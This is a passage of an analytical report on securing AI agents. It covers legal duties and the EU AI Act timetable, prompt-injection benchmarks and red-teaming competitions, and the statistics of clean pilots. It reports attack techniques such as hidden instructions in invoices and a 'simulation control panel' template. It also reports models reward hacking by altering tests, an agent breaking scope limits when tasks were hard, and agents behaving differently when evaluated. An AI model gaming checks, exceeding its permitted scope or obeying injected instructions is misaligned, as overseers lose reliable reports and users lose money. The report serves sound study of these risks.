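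Insurers can turn guidance into a condition of cover by asking about it on an application form. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs more than a password to log in. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. No law had required the customer to use this kind of login, but its answer to the insurer had legal consequences. A firm that tells an insurer its agents have minimal permissions takes a similar risk if nobody has checked those permissions since the agents started work.

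Regulators can often apply general powers to agents without waiting for a new standard. UK and EU data protection law, for instance, requires an organisation to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art, but does not list those measures. A regulator can compare the organisation's conduct with official advice on agents, which also makes it harder for the organisation to argue that nobody knew about prompt injection. Pillsbury notes that in the US, NIST's frameworks are not regulations but frequently influence what supervisors expect, especially in financial services.

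### Guidance and the standard of care

Negligence law can give guidance legal weight even if no contract or regulator has adopted it. A person who suffers harm has to show, among other things, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (National Law Review, 2026) advises companies to treat publications like the joint guidance as industry standards that could establish a duty of care. The general principle is old, but its application here is a prediction by lawyers who advise companies on these risks, and they do not cite a case in which a court has used the joint guidance this way.

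In the best-known US example, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable after two of its tugs lost their coal barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios and had missed the weather reports. No law required radios, and most tug owners did not supply them. The court treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care but decided that an entire industry could fall short of it. By the same reasoning, the invoice firm could not defend itself just by showing that other firms also give their agents too much access. Following the joint guidance exactly would not guarantee that the firm had done enough, either.

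The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he reasoned that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the firm uses its agent to pay a client's bills, and the client would lose £2,000 from each fraudulent payment. If the agent receives two doctored invoices a month, the expected monthly loss is £4,000 multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. Checking every payment against the account on file might cost £100 a month. If this stopped all the fraudulent payments, it would save money whenever more than 2.5 per cent of attacks would otherwise succeed. Paying a clerk £2,000 a month to review every payment would be justified only if that share were above 50 per cent.

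Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows where the lack of validated evaluations matters most. One can conclude that the firm should have bought the cheap check without knowing a precise success rate. Whether it should have paid for the clerk depends almost entirely on a number that it cannot measure well. A claimant therefore has a stronger case when the missing safeguard was cheap, well known and in the official advice, as many limits on access are.

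Some US states go further and reward organisations for following recognised frameworks. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses a defence to certain negligence claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as SP 800-53 or the CIS Controls. The defence covers only data breaches, so it would not help a firm whose agent had paid the wrong supplier. A business must show that its programme conforms to the framework, but need not prove that its measures worked. This suits a field where such proof is scarce, but it could also protect a business whose controls were weak in practice.

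A current case may test what safeguards the law requires of developers. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The filing does not establish that the safeguards were inadequate, that better ones would have prevented the attack, or that OpenAI is legally responsible.

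Even so, the claim shows why the dates of guidance matter. The joint guidance was public in July, and its advice on isolating agents could help someone argue that the risk was known. NIST, CISA and the NSA did not publish their voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation until 16 October, as National Law Review reports, so those practices are weaker evidence of what a developer should have done in July. An organisation that deploys an agent today should keep a record of which version of the advice it followed and why it rejected any recommendation that seemed relevant. Without a record, it may be difficult to show later that a decision was reasonable at the time, although a record will not excuse a bad decision.

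### The EU's postponed deadlines

The six cyber agencies could issue advice and leave organisations to interpret it. The EU had already set binding duties with a start date, but the standards for meeting them were late.

Under the AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cyber security. The Act has no separate category for agents, so their legal position depends mainly on how people use them. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that pays a company's invoices normally would not, so the firm in the example would have few duties under this part of the Act.

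The requirements are broad, and the EU planned to fill in the detail through harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. Following ETSI's EN 304 223 does not give a company this presumption, because it is not a harmonised standard for the Act.

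Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of spring 2025, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date in case that took too long. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. Other parts of the Act did not depend on these standards. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

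The argument for postponing is that companies would otherwise have had to guess. A supplier might pay for an assessment in 2026, discover in 2027 that the standard required something else, and pay again. Without common criteria, two assessors could have reached different conclusions about the same system. Large companies can afford lawyers to deal with such uncertainty, but small ones may decide not to offer the product. A rule that nobody can apply consistently also gives the public less protection than it appears to.

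Critics of the delay argued that people would go without protection while companies continued to use AI to make decisions about them. The legal duties do not depend on harmonised standards, and companies can keep logs or appoint someone to oversee a system without them. Postponement also penalises suppliers that prepared on time. Its effect is lasting, because most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A 16-month delay for the listed uses therefore gives suppliers 16 more months to bring systems to market under the exemption.

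Both sides have a point, because some duties depend on a standard more than others. Without an agreed measure of robustness, an assessor can still check whether a system keeps logs, but can hardly decide whether it is robust enough against attack. The EU could have kept the original date for duties like logging and postponed only those like robustness, though this would have made the timetable more complicated. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent slow work on the standards from delaying the law indefinitely, but they also mean that the EU will face the same choice again if the standards are not ready by December 2027.

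## Why can testing not yet show that an agent is secure?

A standard for an agent's resistance to attack needs a test that assessors can trust, and nobody has validated one yet. Companies, universities and government institutes have attacked AI agents hundreds of thousands of times in tests and published the results. But a test can support the claim that an agent is secure only if it actually measures security, gives stable results, covers the situations that matter and predicts what the agent will do in real use. Current evaluations have weaknesses in all four respects.

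These requirements come from psychometrics, the science of measuring things like ability and attitudes. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies them to agents and argues that errors multiply. In a typical evaluation, somebody writes the tasks, software plays the part of the users and the outside world, and a person or program scores the outcome. Caban gives each of these steps a validity between 0 and 1 and limits the validity of the whole test to their product:

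V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the tasks lose 30 per cent of the valid signal, the simulation 20 per cent and the scoring 25 per cent, then at most 42 per cent remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42). Caban offers the formula as a heuristic, not a proved result, and nobody yet has the values to put into it. The loss from scoring could not be quantified for the five benchmark configurations that Caban examined. The formula is more useful as a warning that careful scoring cannot make up for a badly chosen task.

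### What a success rate measures

Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks, seven of which had flawed tasks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks. This flaw is worse in a security test, because nobody can hijack an agent that does nothing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how eleven models respond to prompt injection. On one of its two tests, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the attacker's instruction in only 4.6 per cent of cases. But it completed only 21.7 per cent of its users' tasks when nobody was attacking it, and Reflection AI attributes the low attack success rate partly to this. A firm that chose an agent only for its resistance to attack might buy one that fails at most of its ordinary work.

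The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wants. Baek and colleagues found in their September 2026 review that benchmarks count different events under this name, from writing forbidden text to changing an outside system. They want testers to distinguish between influencing the model, redirecting the agent and causing harm. At the invoice firm, a hidden instruction might make the model write that a stranger's account is the right one, make the agent request the payment, or cause the bank to send the money. If the bank refuses payments to accounts outside an approved list, the firm would lose no money even if the agent requested the wrong payment every time.

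Developers do not agree on a measure either. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published on prompt injection in 2026. Anthropic gave a success rate for attacks on its browser agent, 31.5 per cent without extra safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. OpenAI gave a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better. Another company published no figures. A buyer cannot convert between these measures, and Anthropic's two figures differ so much that it matters which one a salesperson quotes.

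### Getting the same answer twice

Language models generate text partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this effect in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each attack to 80 per cent with 25. The higher figure is more realistic when attackers can easily try again, as they can when sending invoices by email.

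Repeated attempts also reveal differences that an average hides. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used very strong attacks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that the model resists attacks well in some situations and poorly in others. A buyer cannot tell from the average which kind of situation their own task resembles.

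The test environment can also affect the results. Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points, depending on which language model simulated the customer. Reflection AI ran its tests in its own agent software and warns that the scores are not directly comparable with published results from the benchmarks it adapted. A vendor's score therefore applies to the vendor's set-up. If the invoice firm connects the same model to different tools, it will be using an untested system.

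Scoring is easiest to repeat when a program checks a fact, such as whether money went to a certain account, and harder to repeat when a person or another language model has to judge an answer. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of how much their graders agreed beyond chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failures, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Still, the omission is common enough that readers have reason to ask how a published score was produced.

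### Situations that nobody has tested

Baek and colleagues collected 66 studies of agent security from 2022 to 2026. They looked closely at 22 that had attacked a working agent and released code, prompts or data. Most of these attacks used prompt injection, poisoned memory, malicious tools or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Sixteen of the 22 studies attacked single agents, six attacked groups of agents, and only seven tested a defence. The review also covers 11 benchmarks, ten of which test single agents.

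Few of the 22 studies examined whether an attack's effects last from one session to the next, or whether an agent can mislead or wear down the person who approves its actions. At the invoice firm, a false account number in the agent's memory may do no harm until the following month, long after a short test has ended. A clerk who approves 200 correct payments may not read the next one carefully. Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps are in the studies they selected, and that other research may exist. Ten of the 11 benchmarks come from the same 22 studies, so the two counts are not independent evidence.

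Benchmarks also give poor coverage of some risks that regulators care about. Caban reports an analysis comparing almost 195,000 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 93 per cent of the relevant coverage concerned either a model's tendency to invent facts or the reliability of its performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight.

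Tests of single agents may not predict how groups of agents behave. An agent's behaviour depends on what it reads, and in a group it reads the other agents' work. Baek and colleagues cite research in which malicious content in a shared memory influenced agents that the attacker had never reached directly. They argue that testers cannot capture such effects by repeating a single-agent test on several models.

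If the invoice firm tests one agent and then deploys ten that share their notes, the test result may no longer apply, because one doctored invoice could mislead all ten.

Results from one kind of group of agents may not apply to another. Baek and colleagues compare two studies that included agents arranged in a chain, where each passes its work to the next. In one study, chains were particularly vulnerable to an attacker who altered the messages, while in the other they leaked relatively little private information. The studies measured different things, so both can be right, but neither can establish which arrangement is safest overall.

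### A competition with 272,000 attacks

The best way to find out whether an agent can resist determined attackers is to let them attack it. Gray Swan did this in late 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Indirect prompt injections arrive in material that the agent reads, such as a doctored invoice.

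Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, in 15 it wrote software, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary.

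In most scenarios, the attack also had to remain hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, an overall success rate of about 3.2 per cent. Participants succeeded against every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

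Despite the 0.5 per cent figure, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results (the other four belonged to a trial round). For every model, successes also grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ways to succeed.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker cannot follow up after seeing what the agent does. Participants had more information than most criminals would have. They could read the whole conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had already used. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the separate filters that often protect a model in commercial use.

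Calling these rates an "upper bound" is too strong in some respects, because they average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' and experiments that nobody expected to work, whereas a criminal could start with attacks that have already succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the success rate was 2.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. The official rates also leave out many attacks that caused the harmful action but failed to hide it, even though a firm can still lose money when the agent mentions the payment in its summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of cases, almost twice its official rate.

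Comparisons between models are also problematic because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Suppose an attacker fails 500 times against a model, succeeds once and stops. The success rate is 0.2 per cent. If the attacker instead reuses the successful idea 200 times with small changes, and it works each time, the rate rises to almost 29 per cent although the model is the same. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because each attempt is slightly different.

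Some evidence suggests that the ranking did not depend on how much effort went into attacking each model. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate. A gap as wide as that between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent therefore probably reflects a real difference between the models. The gap between 1.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker evidence of a difference. Dziemian and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

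### Fixed tests and newer models

Many evaluations use a fixed list of attacks, which makes them easy to repeat but does not let the tester adapt to a new defence. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich built for testing agents. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in simulated workplaces they were not designed for.

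The 81 per cent figure comes from one model, now long out of date, so it is not an estimate for current agents. The result depended on the attacks used in the test, since only the attacks differed between the two measurements. Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Zou therefore argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. Zou works for Gray Swan, which sells red-teaming, but CAISI had no product to sell and reached much the same conclusion.

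Reflection AI's results for its own model, Beam, show a similar contrast. In one test, a single fixed attack succeeded in 3.1 per cent of cases, and in 0.3 per cent after the company added a short instruction to ignore commands found in outside material. Reflection AI points out that this test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. It also hired Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated attacker, which could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and worked in different agent software. Individual injection attempts seldom succeeded, but the attacker could still succeed at least once in most scenarios.

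Newer versions have replaced the models in the original competition. Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, the latest in August, according to Reflection AI. The published figures for newer models come mainly from related benchmarks. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes July results in which attackers had up to 15 attempts. They succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases and against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in 20.0 per cent, barely less than the 20.8 per cent for its predecessor. Schneier thinks prompt injection cannot be prevented in general but sees real progress in blocking particular kinds.

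In December, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 2.3 per cent within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

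| Source | Attacks | What the rate counts | Example of a low rate | Example of a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | People who adapt | Successes per attempt | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, rerun | Attacks that had already worked on some model | Successes per attack | Claude Opus 4.5: 2.5% | Qwen3 VL 235B: 53% |
| Schneier, July 2026 | Up to 15 attempts | Success within 15 attempts | Opus 5: 2.0% | GPT 5.6 Luna: 43.9% |
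| Reflection AI, November 2026 | One fixed message | Successes per test case | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0.0% | Inkling 1T: 43.4% |
| iAfrica, December 2026 | Up to 15 attacks | Success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show a trend. They do suggest that a good result on a fixed test may reveal little about an agent's security. The fixed attack almost never worked on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers on Gray Swan's tracker succeeded against the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7 per cent of the time. The models and the software around them differ, so the type of attack may explain only part of the gap.

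### Agents that respond to the test

Test results are less reliable when an agent can interfere with its own evaluation, and some agents can. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) models that raised their scores on software tasks by changing the tests or the scoring code. It calls this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The problem has continued in newer models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and they exploited these in up to 13.9 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of the episodes of cheating, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

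If an agent cheats in a security test, a good score may show only that it satisfied the scoring program. Testers can block the agent's access to the scoring code and review logs of its actions, but they still have to anticipate the loophole or notice it afterwards.

A test can also miss bad behaviour because it never gives the agent a reason to misbehave. Gray Swan gave Beam a hacking exercise with strict limits on which systems it could touch. Beam respected the limits in all five runs where it could finish the exercise within them, but broke them in four of the five runs where it could not. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, but a tester who had tried only the easier version would have seen no problem.

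The six cyber agencies warn in the joint guidance that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Baek and colleagues also discuss agents whose bad behaviour might depend on a hidden trigger, a long history of interactions or signs that someone is monitoring them. More tests of the same kind would not necessarily reveal this behaviour, because the agent could behave well in every test. If a dangerous agent would get the same result as a safe one, the result is not evidence of safety. An organisation can compare test results with records of real use, but it then learns about some failures only after deployment.

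### What imperfect tests are good for

Defenders of testing can reply that a test can be worth running even if it cannot certify that an agent is secure. When a test attack succeeds, the developer can try to fix the fault before a criminal exploits it. Reflection AI, for example, used failures from early rounds of red-teaming to train later versions of Beam. Failed attacks are less useful. After 6,000 attacks failed in one case, Willison (2026) still advised against using a system where prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

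Tests can also help buyers choose between products. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that models differ enough for comparisons to inform users about the risks of each. The tracker supports this. Even an imperfect test can give a firm reason to prefer a model that attackers beat 2.3 per cent of the time to one they beat 94.3 per cent of the time, provided both can do the work.

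The tracker's rankings depend on what it measures. Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs on the reward hacking benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent. A buyer therefore has to check the results for the particular model and risk rather than rely on the developer's name. Even the low rates may be too high for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat in ordinary work.

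Gray Swan's evaluations also call for some caution because it works with companies whose models it tests, including Reflection AI, and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection is some evidence against favouritism. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan also pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which makes the evaluations more independent than developers' own tests. Developers may still train their models to do well on a prominent benchmark, in which case scores could improve faster than security.

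The invoice firm could use the tracker to make a shortlist, but it could not use the 2.3 per cent figure to estimate its monthly losses. That figure covers up to 15 attacks on a model in Gray Swan's scenarios. The firm needs the chance that one doctored invoice fools its own agent, with its own tools and permissions.

Results for individual tasks may be more useful to the firm than an overall rate. In CAISI's experiments, attacks that made the agent download and run a malicious program succeeded often and could have led to further attacks. Attacks that stole large amounts of data succeeded less often but could also have done serious harm. The firm can act on these results without knowing the exact rates for its own agent. An agent that pays invoices doesn't need to run downloaded programs, so the firm can block that action.

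## How much does a clean test or an uneventful pilot prove?

A pilot is a trial on real work at limited scale, and an organisation can use one to learn about its own agent, with its own tools and permissions. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 tasks in a pilot, nobody finds a failure, and its owner wants to give it 10,000 tasks a day. An agent that never fails would produce this record, but an agent that would fail ten times a day at the new volume might produce it too.

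### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent fails at any one task. Assume for now that p is the same for every task and that the tasks are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The agent completes a single task with probability 1 − p, and n tasks in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1 per cent, a clean run of 3,000 tasks would be almost impossible. If p were 0.01 per cent, it would happen 74 per cent of the time. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which so good a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

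(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tasks produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For the agent, 3,000 clean tasks put the limit at 0.1 per cent, or up to ten failures a day at 10,000 tasks a day. The owner would need about 300,000 clean tasks to support a rate below 1 in 100,000.

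The true rate may be far below the limit. The limit depends on how much confidence the owner wants. At 99 per cent confidence, 3/n becomes 4.6/n. A single failure in the pilot raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/n. For the earlier agent that paid six of 300 doctored invoices, the best estimate is 2 per cent and the upper limit is about 4 per cent.

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. The problem is milder for self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death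 to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths, a few million miles could be enough.

The value of a clean test depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Suppose an owner thinks an agent is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. After 520 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same 520 tests reduce it only to 44 per cent.

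### Will the good run continue?

The owner may care less about a limit than about the chance that the agent will keep working. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but only from a starting belief, called a prior. A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible before the pilot. The probability of n clean tasks is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those rates:

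∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the probability of 2n clean tasks is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability that, after n clean tasks, the next n will also be clean:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

This is about one half for any sizeable n, so a long clean run has a roughly even chance of lasting as long again. The argument comes from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which derives it for hours of operation instead of separate tasks. For m further tasks, the formula becomes (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The table applies both methods to an agent that will handle 10,000 tasks a day.

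| Clean tasks in the pilot | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit | Chance of no failures on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 23% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 75% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | One every ten days | 97% |

The uniform prior assumes that a 90 per cent failure rate is as likely as a 1 per cent rate, although nobody would start a pilot with an agent that bad. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when no failures have occurred, and that analysts should use the information they have. It also warns that deliberate caution can lead to bad decisions. An owner who budgets for ten failures a day after 3,000 clean tasks is using the upper limit instead of the expected number, which is about three under the uniform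 prior, and might therefore reject a useful agent.

But a favourable prior needs its own evidence. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer had to start with a 46 per cent belief that it would last that long, so the test added only four percentage points. Bridge builders can justify strong beliefs from long experience with similar bridges, but the owner of a new agent has few comparable systems with known failure rates.

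### How repeated attacks add up

An attacker can fail many times and still win by succeeding once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the prompt-injection competition described above, between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At 0.5 per cent, an attacker has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 500. At 8.5 per cent, eight attempts give about even odds. An attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for even odds, where p is the success rate per attempt, so halving p doubles the number of attempts needed. That helps if attempts are expensive or the firm blocks suspicious senders, but sending an email costs almost nothing.

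If the invoice firm received two doctored invoices a month, its chance of making at least one wrong payment in a year would be 11 per cent at the lower rate and 88 per cent at the higher rate.

An accurate average can still mislead by hiding higher rates in some scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the competition, report that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time overall. The rate was 8.9 per cent in tasks with ordinary tools, 16.2 per cent when the agent operated a computer through the screen, and lower in coding tasks. At 16.2 per cent, an attacker has about even odds of succeeding at least once in four attempts.

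Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, but all the successes came in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If participants spread their attempts evenly and the 13 scenarios were equally vulnerable, the success rate in each of them would be about 1.4 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would then be 76 per cent rather than 39. A firm whose task resembles one of the other 24 scenarios would face a lower risk, but not necessarily zero. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per scenario, so the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 0.9 per cent in a scenario with no successes.

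When the probabilities differ, the correct calculation multiplies the separate chances of avoiding failure:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this formula and find that much of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous inputs. They therefore estimate how likely each test input is to cause the unwanted behaviour, even if it looks harmless in a single run, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest misuse risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. This method gives more information from a small test than counting failures does, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, which is no longer true when attackers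 change their approach.

### When tasks and attacks are not independent

Independence is only an approximation, and it can be wrong in either direction. Repeating an attack that the model reliably recognises adds little, as Gray Swan's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested.

Attackers also learn, so later attempts are more dangerous. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker who has found a way past a resistant model can therefore expect a success rate far above 0.5 per cent on the next attempt. The same method may also work in other settings. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Firms that use the same model could all become vulnerable at about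 the same time.

Ordinary tasks resemble one another too. If the pilot's 3,000 invoices came from 120 suppliers with 25 invoices each, the agent may have succeeded repeatedly for the same reason. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 invoices then count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.34 per cent. The correction is approximate, but it shows how much less evidence similar tests can provide than the same number of independent ones.

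Red-teaming results need even more care. Kaur counts 100 attacks by one expert, each adapted to the last failure, as a single trial because they form one campaign. A report that 1,000 attacks failed might therefore describe only ten campaigns. Even if those ten were independent, the chance that the next campaign will succeed could still be as high as 26 per cent.

The same assumption can make a second agent look like a better check than it is. Wording that fools one language model may well fool another. If an attack fools the first agent once in 100 attempts and the second misses one error in 100, wrong payments could therefore be more frequent than the one in 10,000 attempts expected if the agents failed independently. Butler and Finelli described this problem for separately written programs that vote on each result, and argued that no practical experiment could establish that such programs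 fail independently at very low rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure makes another's more likely.

### From the pilot to wider use

All these calculations assume that the agent and its work stay the same. A new model breaks that assumption, and a change to the instructions or the software around the model may break it too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure seems able to establish confidence in the repair. An owner who wants to rely on a clean run alone should start counting again after each significant change.

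If the owner restarts the count after each failure, the board also needs to know about the earlier runs, because an agent that hasn't improved can eventually produce a clean run by chance. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent and the owner changes the agent after every failure without improving it. Each new start has a 5 per cent chance of reaching 3,000 clean tasks, so after 14 starts the owner is more likely than not to have had a clean run.

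New tools give the agent new ways to fail. If the invoice agent could not edit supplier records during the pilot, its 3,000 clean invoices are almost no evidence of how well it would edit those records. New data can do the same, for instance when a firm pilots the agent on domestic invoices and then gives it foreign ones. As Kaur notes, a clean test cannot be used to set a limit on failures in real use unless the owner has some reason to think the test resembles real use.

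The owner can sometimes correct for a known difference between the pilot and later work. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this by weighting the results. If foreign invoices made up 10 per cent of the pilot but will make up 30 per cent of later work, each failure on a foreign invoice counts three times. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of invoice that never appeared in the pilot.

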